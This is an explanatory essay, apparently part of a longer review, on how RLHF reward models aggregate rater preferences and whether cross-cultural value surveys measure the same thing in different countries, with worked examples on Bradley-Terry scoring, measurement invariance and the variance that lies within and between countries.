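In RLHF, developers use the raters' choices to train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a numerical score, *r*. They usually assume that the scores relate to the choices by a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater picks A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Only the gap matters, since adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With a single pair of answers and many raters, one can simply turn the formula round and compute the gap from *p*, the proportion who picked A:

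*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose raters judge two replies to the daughter who asked a chatbot about a job abroad. Reply A urges her to talk to her mother first, and reply B helps her plan the move. One group, 60% of the raters, picks A 90% of the time, and the other group picks A 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the fitted gap is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. Fitted separately, the larger group's gap would be about 2.20 and the smaller group's about −1.39.

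The pooled figure of 0.49 describes neither group, since the larger one favours A far more strongly than that and the smaller one favours B. The average of the two gaps, weighted by group size, is higher, at 0.76. A population without groups, in which everyone leaned slightly towards A and picked it 62% of the time, would produce the same 0.49.

More ratings of the same kind would not separate these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more are needed. Developers could also record each rater's group, if they knew which groups mattered.

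Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe pooling as assuming that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting choices are noisy observations of a common truth. This is the same equation as the one for a person's height, with the reward gap as the true height and disagreement as the error. The assumption is fair if raters are checking arithmetic, but in the example it treats the choices of 40% of the population as error.

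Further training can magnify a small gap in reward. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β × gap), where β sets how strongly the model follows the reward. If the model gave the two replies equally often beforehand and β is 1, it will give A 62% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 10, it will give A more than 99% of the time. Many developers discard the minority's preferences before they fit the rewards, by taking a majority vote on each pair.

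With three or more answers, fitting one set of scores amounts to choosing a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by their *Borda score*, which is the probability that a random rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose reply C helps the daughter plan the move and suggests phoning her mother tonight. In a new group of raters, 60% rank the replies A, C, B and 40% rank them C, B, A. Reply A scores 0.6 because 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. Reply C scores 0.7, the average of the 40% who prefer it to A and the 100% who prefer it to B. The reward model therefore ranks C first, although most raters prefer A.

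C may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But choosing a compromise over a majority favourite means deciding whose values count, and here the developers decided that by choosing a statistical formula. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on the same choices without a separate reward model.

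### Preferences as stand-ins for values

A perfect account of what raters prefer might not describe what they value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question each assumption behind what they call the "preferentist" view, which holds that preferences adequately represent values and that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences.

One assumption is that people choose what they prefer, apart from random slips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that errors are often systematic, because the wording of a question or the first number people see can push everyone the same way. Choices alone also don't reveal which ones were errors, since the same behaviour could in principle come from someone pursuing her goals imperfectly or someone pursuing the opposite goals. This is a serious difficulty for a machine that has to infer values from everything people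 do. It is more manageable in a rating task, where researchers can test for a particular bias, for example by giving raters long and short versions of the same advice.

A reward also places all answers on one scale, which assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedoms. Someone may prefer neither but not think them equally good. If such people have to choose and split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model gives both options the same reward, as it would if everyone thought them equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that preference data can't reveal people's values in such cases, because there is no preference to record. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single scale is often adequate for narrow tasks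 such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know roughly how much comfort they would give up to save an hour.

Their most important objection for measurement is that a preference doesn't include its reasons. They suggest dividing a decision into three stages. A rater might first judge that reply A is more respectful and reply B more useful, then weigh respect against usefulness for this particular user, and then choose. RLHF records only the choice. Even developers who ask about several qualities may not keep the answers separate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that InstructGPT's annotators considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but that their feedback was combined into a single reward. Without the reasons, it is hard to predict what a rater would want in a case unlike those she has seen.

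Well-designed comparisons can recover some of the reasons behind raters' choices. If raters still prefer the reply that mentions the mother when it is shorter and blunter, length and tone don't explain their choice. But to measure respect for parents, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as respect and design the comparisons to test for it. Most of the audited papers leave out that definition.

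Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are stable. People learn, get used to what is available to them, and sometimes try to change what they like, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it. They also take other people's preferences and social norms into account. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about current systems, arguing that a model that fits a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. Aiming for what a person would want if she were better informed is a partial remedy, but it doesn't help when her values themselves have changed.

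Finally, the preferentist view assumes that adding up preferences gives the right target for a system that serves many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. The total may be a good estimate of how much users would enjoy the model but a bad estimate of whether they think it is right, all things considered. A different question could have measured whether they think it is right, so this objection applies more to using whatever ratings are available than to adding them up.

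Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out that some of this misses what raters do. A rater in RLHF usually judges how well a reply meets some standard, such as following the user's instructions, rather than saying what she wants for herself. On this reading, developers are teaching models a standard and wrongly describing it as people's preferences. The ratings could be good evidence about the standard even if they are weak evidence about the rater's own values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and choose standards to suit each system's social role. Either way, someone has to state the standard, which an instruction to interpret "harmless" as one sees fit fails to do.

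### "No need to solve human values"

Many developers would reply that feedback that works is enough, even without a theory of value. People are often much better at recognising good behaviour than at defining it. A parent who can't define kindness can still teach a child by telling her when she has been unkind.

The audit's most striking example of this attitude is the phrase "No need to solve human values", from a paper by OpenAI researchers, but the phrase is more guarded in context. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether weaker supervisors can bring out the abilities of stronger models, hoping eventually to align a model that could do alignment research itself. An appendix lists the assumptions such a plan would need. One is that developers can align this model well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" without first settling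 hard philosophical questions about values and how to combine them. The audit leaves out that Burns and colleagues don't think these assumptions are necessarily valid by default, and that they say researchers should test them or prepare for their failure.

The reply is quite strong for that limited aim, since it would be odd to delay work on preventing disasters until philosophers agree on a definition of autonomy. Raters who disagree about filial duty will almost all agree that a model should not help poison a city's water. Kirk and colleagues likewise expect less disagreement about extreme cases than about marginal ones, and Halpern and colleagues say that pooled feedback has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

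The reply is much weaker as a defence of the claim that a model is aligned with human values. In the example of the two groups, the feedback worked as a training reward, but the developers also settled a dispute about family duty in favour of one group without knowing that there was a dispute. The InstructGPT paper avoids this mistake. As the audit quotes it, the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". A developer who claims no more than this doesn't need a theory of value, but one who sells the same model around the world as value-aligned needs at least to say which values it is aligned with and whose they are.

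### Which values newer papers measure

The audit stops in 2024. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to August 2025 in the main archive of research on language processing. The papers all concern what they call *sociotechnical alignment*, the work of specifying, modelling and evaluating socially desirable behaviour by AI systems in different social contexts. The largest group, 75 papers, treats alignment as optimising preferences. Another 28 deal with values, 22 with morals and 16 with culture. The rest cover topics such as bias, safety and personalisation.

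Preferences are thus the main topic of only 27% of these papers, whereas they stood in for values in 82% of the audited papers. The two reviews chose and sorted their papers differently, so this gap doesn't show that the field has changed. It suggests that the audit's figure depends a good deal on its starting point.

Researchers in this newer sample who measure values explicitly tend to borrow from social science. They often use Schwartz's theory for values and, for morals, Moral Foundations Theory, which describes recurring moral concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. For culture, they draw on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, such as how far people accept authority or avoid uncertainty, and on population surveys like the World Values Survey. They then compare a model's answers with human answers or with the theory's predictions.

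Other papers use "values" for whatever their method can detect, including patterns inside a model, lists of rules or a company's priorities. Dönmez and Falenska's annotators most often labelled a paper's aim "underspecified", though they judged from titles and abstracts, and some of these papers may be clearer in the full text. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers who have measured only general preferences avoid the term "human values" unless they can justify the step from preferences to values.

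Some developers now write the standards out. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) takes items from Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude, has a language model grade each reply on every item, and combines the grades with weights that anyone can inspect and change. This separates qualities that a single reward mixes together. The scoring can still be wrong, because the bottom of an item's scale typically covers both a reply that lacked the behaviour and a conversation that didn't call for it. A zero for candour could mean that the model was evasive or that there was nothing to be candid about.

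A clear definition can also assume the answer to a disputed question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and mapped the results onto Schwartz's ten values, alongside profiles of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. Unlike most of the audited papers, theirs defines values explicitly. It describes human values as socially and culturally shaped principles that guide judgement and behaviour, and a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" behind its judgements in different contexts. On this definition, a model whose preferences changed with every context would have no values, rather than unstable ones.

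## Do value questionnaires measure the same thing in different cultures?

When Zhang and colleagues compared language models with respondents to the World Values Survey, they had to assume that the questions measured the same thing in each country. Anyone who says that Egyptians value tradition more than Swedes do makes the same assumption. The assumption can fail even if the questionnaire works well within each country. A Dane and a Korean may care equally about honouring their parents, but people can more easily agree with "I consult my parents before major decisions" where parents usually help pay for a home.

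Survey methodologists call the condition for such comparisons *measurement invariance*: the items have to relate to the value in the same way in every group. To test it, they use a fuller version of the equation for a person's height:

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*

Here *x* is a person's answer to one item, and *η* (eta) is how strongly they hold the value. The *loading*, *λ* (lambda), is how much the answer rises when *η* rises by one unit. The *intercept*, *τ* (tau), is the expected answer from someone whose *η* is zero, and *ε* is random error. Values have no natural zero, so researchers choose one, for example by setting one group's average at zero. An intact ruler has a *λ* of 1 and a *τ* of 0. Breaking off its first two centimetres raises *τ* to 2.

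Suppose people in two groups rate how similar they are to a woman who consults her parents before major decisions. The loading is 0.8 in both groups. Group A has an intercept of 3.0 and an average *η* of 0. Group B has an intercept of 3.6, because parents there usually pay for weddings and flats, and an average *η* of −0.25. The errors average out, so the groups' average scores are:

A: 3.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.0

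B: 3.6 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 3.4

Group B scores higher although its members hold the value less strongly. Everyone may have answered honestly, and the translation may be perfect.

Methodologists distinguish three main levels of invariance, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Nothing yet |
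| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Group averages |

Metric invariance is enough for studying relationships because adding a constant to everyone's answers doesn't change a slope. If *η* rises by 0.5 with every ten years of age in both groups, and both loadings are 0.8, answers rise by 0.4 per decade in both groups, regardless of their intercepts. If group B's loading were 0.2, its answers would rise by only 0.1, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that age matters less in group B.

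The usual test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. A researcher first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then forces the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts as well, checking at each step whether the fit gets much worse. Researchers commonly accept a drop of about 0.01 in a fit index that has a maximum of 1. Methodologists adopted such cutoffs because the older significance test was often too strict and depended on sample size.

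The invariance test compares items with one another, so it can't detect a shift that affects all of them alike. If every item about parents had an intercept 0.4 higher in group B, with loadings of 0.8, the data would look the same as if B's members held the value 0.5 units more strongly. Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees" that researchers can compare the measures. But a good statistical fit shows only that the test found no problem, so Bratt (2025) is right to object, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, that it can't guarantee this.

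### Schwartz's questionnaires

The 21-item PVQ in the European Social Survey does not meet the condition needed to compare country averages. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) report in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* that earlier researchers could distinguish only seven values in these data and had to merge some neighbouring pairs. The seven values met the metric condition but not the scalar one. A researcher can therefore compare how age relates to the importance of tradition in Portugal and Norway, but a higher average in Portugal would not show that tradition matters more to people there.

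Having only about two items per value was part of the problem. When Cieciuch and Davidov compared Poland and Germany, the 40-item version reached scalar invariance for every value except stimulation. They attributed this to the larger number of items, since a value can pass if at least two of its items have equal loadings and intercepts in both countries. But more items also give a researcher more chances to find two that happen to match, so some of the improvement may come from the invariance test being easier to pass.

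Schwartz and his colleagues then rewrote the questionnaire to measure 19 narrower values with three items each. They replaced two-sentence portraits with single sentences and worded every item in terms of what is important to the person. Cieciuch and colleagues tested this version on about 3,000 people in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, after dropping nine items that were only weakly related to the values they were meant to measure. All 19 values met the metric condition, and ten met the scalar condition. All 19 met the scalar condition under a more lenient test that tolerates small differences between countries.

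This is a clear improvement, but the samples were volunteers, whose average age was 19.5 in New Zealand and 42.3 in Finland. None of the countries is in Africa, East Asia or Latin America. Cieciuch and colleagues say the result needs checking on population data.

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) tested a later revision of the questionnaire on a much wider range of people, with 53,472 respondents using 32 language versions. Almost all the values were invariant at the configural and metric levels. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. Across the groups, the values also fell around the circle in exactly the order the theory predicts.

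These results, like the similar circles from 67 nations, would be surprising if the portraits had unrelated meanings in different cultures, or if values had no content before a situation arose. They support comparing how values relate to age, religion or voting across the 49 groups. Comparing the groups' averages would also require equal intercepts.

Earlier results from China were mixed. One reanalysis found that five of six Chinese samples fitted Schwartz's circle rather poorly, though a later study of 10,652 university students supported it. For *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the revised questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. The resulting circle broadly matched the theory, although some values were in different positions. Internal consistency ranged from an alpha of .47 for humility to .81 for protecting nature.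 Respondents rated the security of society as most important and power as least important.

Wang and colleagues tested four broad groupings of values for invariance between the sexes and between age groups within China, so their study can't show whether Chinese averages are comparable with those from other countries. It also relied heavily on schoolchildren, with 58% of respondents whose age and sex were recorded being under 18.

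The Chinese study also illustrates a problem that no invariance test can detect. Wang and colleagues name filial piety as a core value of Confucian culture, but they kept the content of the original questionnaire, which has no separate scale for it. Invariance tests only compare answers to the questions asked, so a questionnaire could be perfectly invariant between Denmark and China and still omit something that many Chinese people consider central. Fixing this failure of content validity would require new items.

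### The Inglehart-Welzel scales

The evidence is much worse for the scales that Inglehart and Welzel developed. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, along with two newer indices by Welzel, on World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) reports that they concluded the scales were mostly not comparable across countries, except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies. Researchers who use the map to say which culture a language model resembles rarely limit their comparisons to those societies.

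One of the newer indices is meant to measure *emancipative values*, or how far people want authority over their own lives and grant the same to others. It averages four components with three items each:

- *Autonomy*: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and not obedience.
- *Choice*: how acceptable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are.
- *Equality*: whether men and women should have equal claims to education, jobs and political leadership.
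- *Voice*: how much priority to give to free speech and to people's say in government, at work and in their communities.

Alemán and Woods tested a shortened version of this index in only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, with just one country in three of them. Sokolov tested the full index in all ten, using data from 2010 to 2014. In every zone, at least one item had a loading below 0.3, statistically indistinguishable from zero, or negative. A negative loading means that people with more emancipative answers overall tended to give the less emancipative answer to that item. The index therefore failed even the configural condition. The pattern of loadings differed even among the three zones with the most developed countries, where Welzel's theory would predict the most coherent answers.

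The choice component did much better, meeting the metric and scalar conditions on the lenient test across all ten zones and across all the countries in the survey. Sokolov suggests that nearly all traditional societies had strict norms about sex and reproduction, so people everywhere recognise the same conflict over them, whereas ideas about political liberty and permissive parenting are more Western. It may also be that divorce and abortion are fairly specific acts, which leave respondents less to interpret than "obedience" does. If so, the result supports asking narrower questions.

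### Does a failed test show a difference in meaning?

Welzel and Inglehart dispute that these failures discredit their scales. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), they argue that a scale's country averages can be strongly linked to other variables even when individuals' answers to its items are uncorrelated. They want researchers to judge scales mainly by those links. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complains that the usual emphasis on internal coherence leads researchers to reject useful measures.

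Part of their defence is an arithmetic argument in *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) that invariance tests often fail because answer scales have a top and a bottom and countries differ in their averages. The effect can be shown with just two yes/no questions.

Suppose that 90% of people in one country accept divorce and 50% accept abortion. The two answers are as closely related as they can be if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. In that case, 50% accept both. If the answers were unrelated, 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% would accept both. The covariance is the difference, 0.05. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two answers, 0.3 and 0.5, gives the highest possible correlation, 0.33. In general, if shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the population agree with the two items, and *p*₁ is larger, the limit is:

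maximum *r* = √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₁) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₂))]

In a second country, where 60% accept divorce and 50% accept abortion, the correlation between the two answers can be at most 0.82. People in both countries may understand the questions identically, and no one in either country accepts abortion but rejects divorce. Yet the correlations differ widely, and a standard factor analysis would find different loadings.

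Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023) that there are factor models designed for yes-or-no answers. These models assume that each person has a continuous leaning and says yes once that leaning passes a threshold. A 90% agreement rate then just means that the threshold for accepting divorce is low. In the example, such a model would find that the underlying leanings are almost perfectly correlated in both countries.

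Sokolov had used an estimation method for ordered categories because nine of the twelve items in the index have them. The limit on correlations also can't explain his negative loadings, because it makes positive correlations smaller but doesn't reverse them. Closed scales probably explain some failed tests, particularly where researchers treated a few answer categories as a continuous scale, but they are unlikely to explain all of Sokolov's result.

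*Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023), a rejoinder, supports the arithmetic with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration. It concludes that when countries' averages differ, the standard signs of non-invariance are inconclusive. That seems right as a warning against inferring from a failed test alone that the questions mean different things in different countries. But an inconclusive test doesn't show that people understood the questions alike, so anyone comparing the averages still needs another reason to trust them.

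### Is the index a trait or a tally?

Welzel and Inglehart also deny that their index needs to pass the test. They regard it as formative, meaning that the answers define the construct, rather than reflective, meaning that one underlying value causes all the answers. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, where a researcher can add up the units of beer, wine and spirits that people drink even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine. On this view, a country's emancipative values score is a tally of how far its people have moved towards freedom and equality in several areas, whether or not those areas are correlated.

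Sokolov gives several reasons to doubt this. He imagines that the next survey leaves out one of the four components. Judging by how researchers use the index, he thinks they would still feel able to estimate a country's missing score from the other three and use the shortened index in much the same way. The components would then be interchangeable signs of something deeper, as in a reflective measure. He adds that most items are strongly correlated when all countries are pooled.

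The thought experiment isn't decisive, because the parts of a formative index can be correlated too. A country's income predicts its life expectancy fairly well, but combining the two in an index doesn't require assuming that a single hidden trait causes both.

Sokolov's stronger objection comes from the theory behind the index. Inglehart and Welzel hold that prosperity changes what individuals value, that individuals then act differently, and that their actions help bring about democracy. If individuals' values help cause democracy, the theory needs a measure that captures the same values in individuals from different countries, and a tally of national progress can't do that.

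A formative measure, which adds up separate items, still needs items that are comparable across countries, just as adding up alcohol units works only if a unit is the same amount everywhere. If respondents in one country agree with almost anything an interviewer reads out, their answers on gender equality will distort the country's total. Sokolov says researchers can, and generally should, test whether formative measures are equivalent across countries. Rudnev had earlier tried to fit a formative model to the self-expression index, but it did not converge. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), he objects that researchers who defend an index as formative take for granted that they already know what they are measuring. Meuleman and colleagues also find too little theoretical argument for treating values as formative.

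A formative reading is still legitimate if researchers accept that two countries can get the same total in different ways. For example, people in one country might accept divorce but think men should have priority for jobs, while people in the other believe the reverse. The total would correctly describe both countries' overall progress as Welzel defines it, but a developer who tuned a model to match the total might produce one whose answers about divorce and jobs fit neither country.

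### Do links to other variables show that a scale works?

The most impressive evidence for the index is that it predicts other things well. Sokolov reports that, according to Welzel and Inglehart, their value measures explain 60–80% of the variation in indicators of economic development, cultural legacy and institutional performance across about 100 countries. A meaningless measure would be unlikely to do that. Welzel and Inglehart also argue that items are only weakly related among individuals partly because of random error, which largely disappears when researchers average over a thousand or more people.

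Averaging does remove random error, but, as with the broken ruler, it doesn't remove an error that every reading shares, and a whole country can share one. Sokolov adds a term for this to the equation. A person's answer is then the true attitude, plus an error *u* that is the same for everyone in the country, plus an individual error *ε*:

*y* = *η* + *u* + *ε*

The shared error could come from a poor translation, for example, or from local habits in using answer scales. Suppose people in two countries are equally favourable to something and would all choose 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. The average will be close to 4 in a country where people prefer extreme answers and close to 3 in one where people avoid them. This is an extreme case, and Sokolov acknowledges that average response styles often differ little between countries.

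A shared error can also create a correlation between two variables. If people in rich countries used the top of the scale more often, their scores would correlate with national wealth even if their values didn't. Meuleman and colleagues therefore object that testing a scale by its correlations with other variables presupposes that its scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, concede that factor analysis can mislead when researchers apply it narrowly to data that violate its assumptions, but warn that a result may fit the theory and still be biased.

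In the one case Sokolov could check, the bias had little practical effect. Across countries, the simple average for choice correlated at −.499 with people's willingness to fight for their country. When he corrected the averages for measurement error, the correlation weakened to −.443, which would not change the conclusion. He could not make the same correction for the other three components because they had failed the configural test.

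The index's predictive success also doesn't show that it needs all its parts. Across about 60 countries, the full index correlates at .83 with a measure of effective democracy, while choice alone correlates at .81, voice at .58 and autonomy at .57. Choice and equality together explain 66% of the variation in that measure, compared with 69% for the whole index. If researchers should judge a scale by its links to other variables, as Welzel and Inglehart propose, they have little reason here to prefer the twelve-item index to its choice component, which is shorter and has better evidence of comparability.

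### Statistical repairs

Exact scalar invariance is rare in surveys of many countries, so methodologists have developed ways to compare averages without it. Each method assumes something about where the differences between groups lie.

The groups from the beginning show how the oldest repair, *partial invariance*, works. Suppose the researcher asks three more questions about parents, each with a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 3.0 in both groups. Group A averages 3.0 on every question. Group B averages 2.8 on the three new ones and 3.4 on consulting parents. A simple average over the four questions gives B 2.95, which correctly places it below A but understates the gap. If the researcher instead keeps the intercepts of the three new questions equal across groups and lets the fourth vary, she correctly finds that B's *η* is −0.25 and that its intercept for consulting parents is 0.6 higher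 than A's.

But the same averages fit another explanation. Members of B could hold the value more strongly, with *η* at +0.5. Consulting parents would then be the only comparable question, and the other three would have intercepts 0.6 too low in B (2.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 is also 2.8). The researcher therefore has to assume that she knows which questions are comparable, and she usually needs at least two. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found partial invariance insufficient, while a more detailed simulation study found that it worked under various conditions.

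The *alignment method* automates the choice. It starts with separate loadings and intercepts for every group, then looks for the group averages and variances that make as many loadings and intercepts as possible equal across groups. In the example, it would choose the first explanation, with one unusual question, over the second, with three. It mainly assumes that the simplest pattern that fits is the true one. As a rule of thumb, it works well if fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, although it sometimes works when half do. If all of them differ, it will find a simpler pattern than the true one.

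*Approximate Bayesian invariance* is a lenient test. All 19 of Schwartz's values passed it in eight countries, and choice passed it across the World Values Survey. The researcher assumes that the differences between groups are scattered around zero with a small variance, such as 0.01, rather than requiring them to be exactly zero. A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of the differences should be smaller than 0.2. The method suits many small differences that cancel out. A shift of 0.6 would be six standard deviations from zero, and the method would tend to pull that estimate towards the average of the groups and distort the other estimates.

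Researchers choose the variance, and a larger one makes the test easier to pass. Leitgöb and colleagues say that simulation studies have not settled which value to use. They also cite evidence that models which seem to fit well can still have an unwanted effect on the ranking of countries. So when a scale passes an approximate test, it is worth checking how much difference the researchers tolerated and whether a stricter limit changes the ranking.

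Both alignment and the Bayesian method also assume that most groups are alike. But countries often share a religion, language or history with their neighbours, so they may form several clusters that each interpret a question differently. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that the methods would then treat the largest cluster as the invariant one. If 30 of 40 countries in a survey were European, the European reading of "obedience" could become the standard, and an equally coherent reading in the other ten would count as a deviation. Feminist and anthropological critics fear something similar. Researchers can use a newer technique, mixture multigroup factor analysis, to look for such clusters and compare countries within each one.

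A repair can do harm when its assumption fails. *The Mismeasure of Culture*, which defends comparisons without invariance, applies alignment to a scale of how fair people in 30 countries think their society is. The article reports that 52% of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries. Alignment removed most of the differences between national averages and even moved Turkey, Serbia and Greece slightly above India. The unadjusted scores were more strongly related to the quality of government than the aligned scores were, which suggests that alignment removed some real differences. With this much non-invariance, though, Leitgöb and colleagues would recommend looking for another method.

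None of these repairs shows why people in one country answer a question differently, but researchers can ask them. In *web probing*, researchers follow a survey question with an open one, such as what the respondent had in mind when answering. If people in group B explain that they consult their parents because their parents are paying, the researcher can rewrite the question. If they say that consulting their parents is what honour means, the groups differ about the value itself, and better wording won't remove the difference.

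### Which comparisons survive

Researchers can reliably use Schwartz's values to compare relationships across cultures, such as whether people who care about tradition also tend to be older or more religious. Comparing country averages is safer for some values than for others, and the evidence for those comparisons comes from a narrower set of countries. Among the Inglehart-Welzel measures, country averages for choice have the best support. Scores on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map are best read as summaries of how countries differ.

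Whether an intercept shift can reverse a ranking also depends on the size of the difference between groups. In the example of the two groups, a shift of 0.6 reversed a small gap in a value, but it could not have reversed a gap of two points on the answer scale. Before relying on a ranking, a researcher can calculate how large a shift would overturn it and judge whether a shift that large is plausible. The order of neighbouring countries in a league table will often fail this check, while the order of countries at opposite ends may pass easily.

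Simple averages can also be good enough when a questionnaire fails a strict test of invariance. Bratt compared them with scores adjusted for non-invariance, using answers about social and political trust from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries over 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. The two sets of country scores were practically indistinguishable. However, trust is not a value in Schwartz's sense, and Bratt says that the result depends on the data and warns that simple averages can make scores look more precise than they are.

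Trends over time need the same care as comparisons between countries. If parents in 1990 took "obedience" to mean doing as one is told, and parents in 2020 took it to mean mostly good manners, the intercept may have changed along with the value. The high correlations between successive survey waves can't rule this out, because a change shared by all countries wouldn't lower them.

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by making a claim about answers instead of values. Suppose 70% of respondents in one country and 30% in another say divorce is acceptable. Comparing these figures requires a good translation and comparable samples, but no factor model. If a national majority is the right comparison, a developer could use the figures to check whether an AI model's advice about divorce would surprise most people in either country. To claim that the first country values freedom more, the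 developer would need evidence that accepting divorce reflects the same value in both countries.

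## Is nationality a good stand-in for culture?

Countries may be the wrong groups to compare, even when good translation and comparable samples make the comparison fair. Researchers who study *cultural alignment*, which is how closely a model's answers match those of people in a given culture, still mostly use countries, largely for practical reasons. The big value surveys draw a separate sample in each country, so anyone can download a national average and compare it with a model's answer. Developers also often know which country a user is in and little else about them. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) found only one earlier study of models' values that focused on demographic groups. That study, by Santurkar and colleagues, covered only the United States.

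A small example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose people in two countries rate how similar they are to a woman who consults her parents before major decisions, on a scale from 0 to 6. In country A, a fifth of the population gives each answer from 1 to 5, so the average is 3. In country B, a fifth gives each answer from 2 to 6, so the average is 4. The variance within each country, which is the average squared distance from the country's own mean, is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. The two national averages each lie half a point from the overall mean of 3.5, so the variance between countries is 0.5² = 0.25. The share of all variation that lies between the countries is therefore:

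0.25 / (0.25 + 2) = 11%

The other 89% of the variation lies within the countries. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from A gives the higher answer 24% of the time, and the two tie 16% of the time. A model that answered 4, the average in B, would be 1.2 points away from a resident of B on average, compared with 1.4 points if it answered 3, the average in A. Tailoring the model to the country brings it only slightly closer to residents' answers, and 40% of residents are closer to the other country's average than to their own.

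### How much variation lies between countries

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (*Does Country Equate with Culture?*, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework for work-related values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. The share between countries ranged from 16.6% for individualism to 20.8% for power distance, the extent to which people accept unequal power.

The share also depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated it for 243 questions from the World Values Survey, which 87,882 people in 59 countries had answered. They then had independent judges sort many of the questions by subject:

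| Subject | Average share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

The share did not exceed half for any question. It was highest for sexuality, which overlaps with the choice items in Welzel's index. So national averages are most useful on a subject where researchers also have the best grounds for comparing them.

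The importance people attach to family hardly varied between countries, though Danes and Koreans may still disagree about what family members owe one another.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three surveys that measured values in different ways, the largest with 84,887 respondents. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are false. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings. Schwartz counts deference to parents as part of conformity, so nationality may be a better guide to that part of honouring one's parents than to most other values.

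Defenders of national averages think these percentages are irrelevant. In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is by definition collective, so differences between individuals are no evidence against national culture. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that draws people towards a central tendency while other forces also act on them. They think averaging removes the noise in individual answers and reveals that tendency.

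They have a point about noise. Random error in people's answers counts as variation within countries, so the published percentages understate the real share of variation between countries. If half of the within-country variance in the example were error, the true share between countries would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20% rather than 11%. Errors that a whole country shares can have the opposite effect. But the defence is stronger for describing countries than for advising people. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, and a woman in country B who answered 2 gains little from a model tuned to an answer of 4.

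### Country compared with age, education and religion

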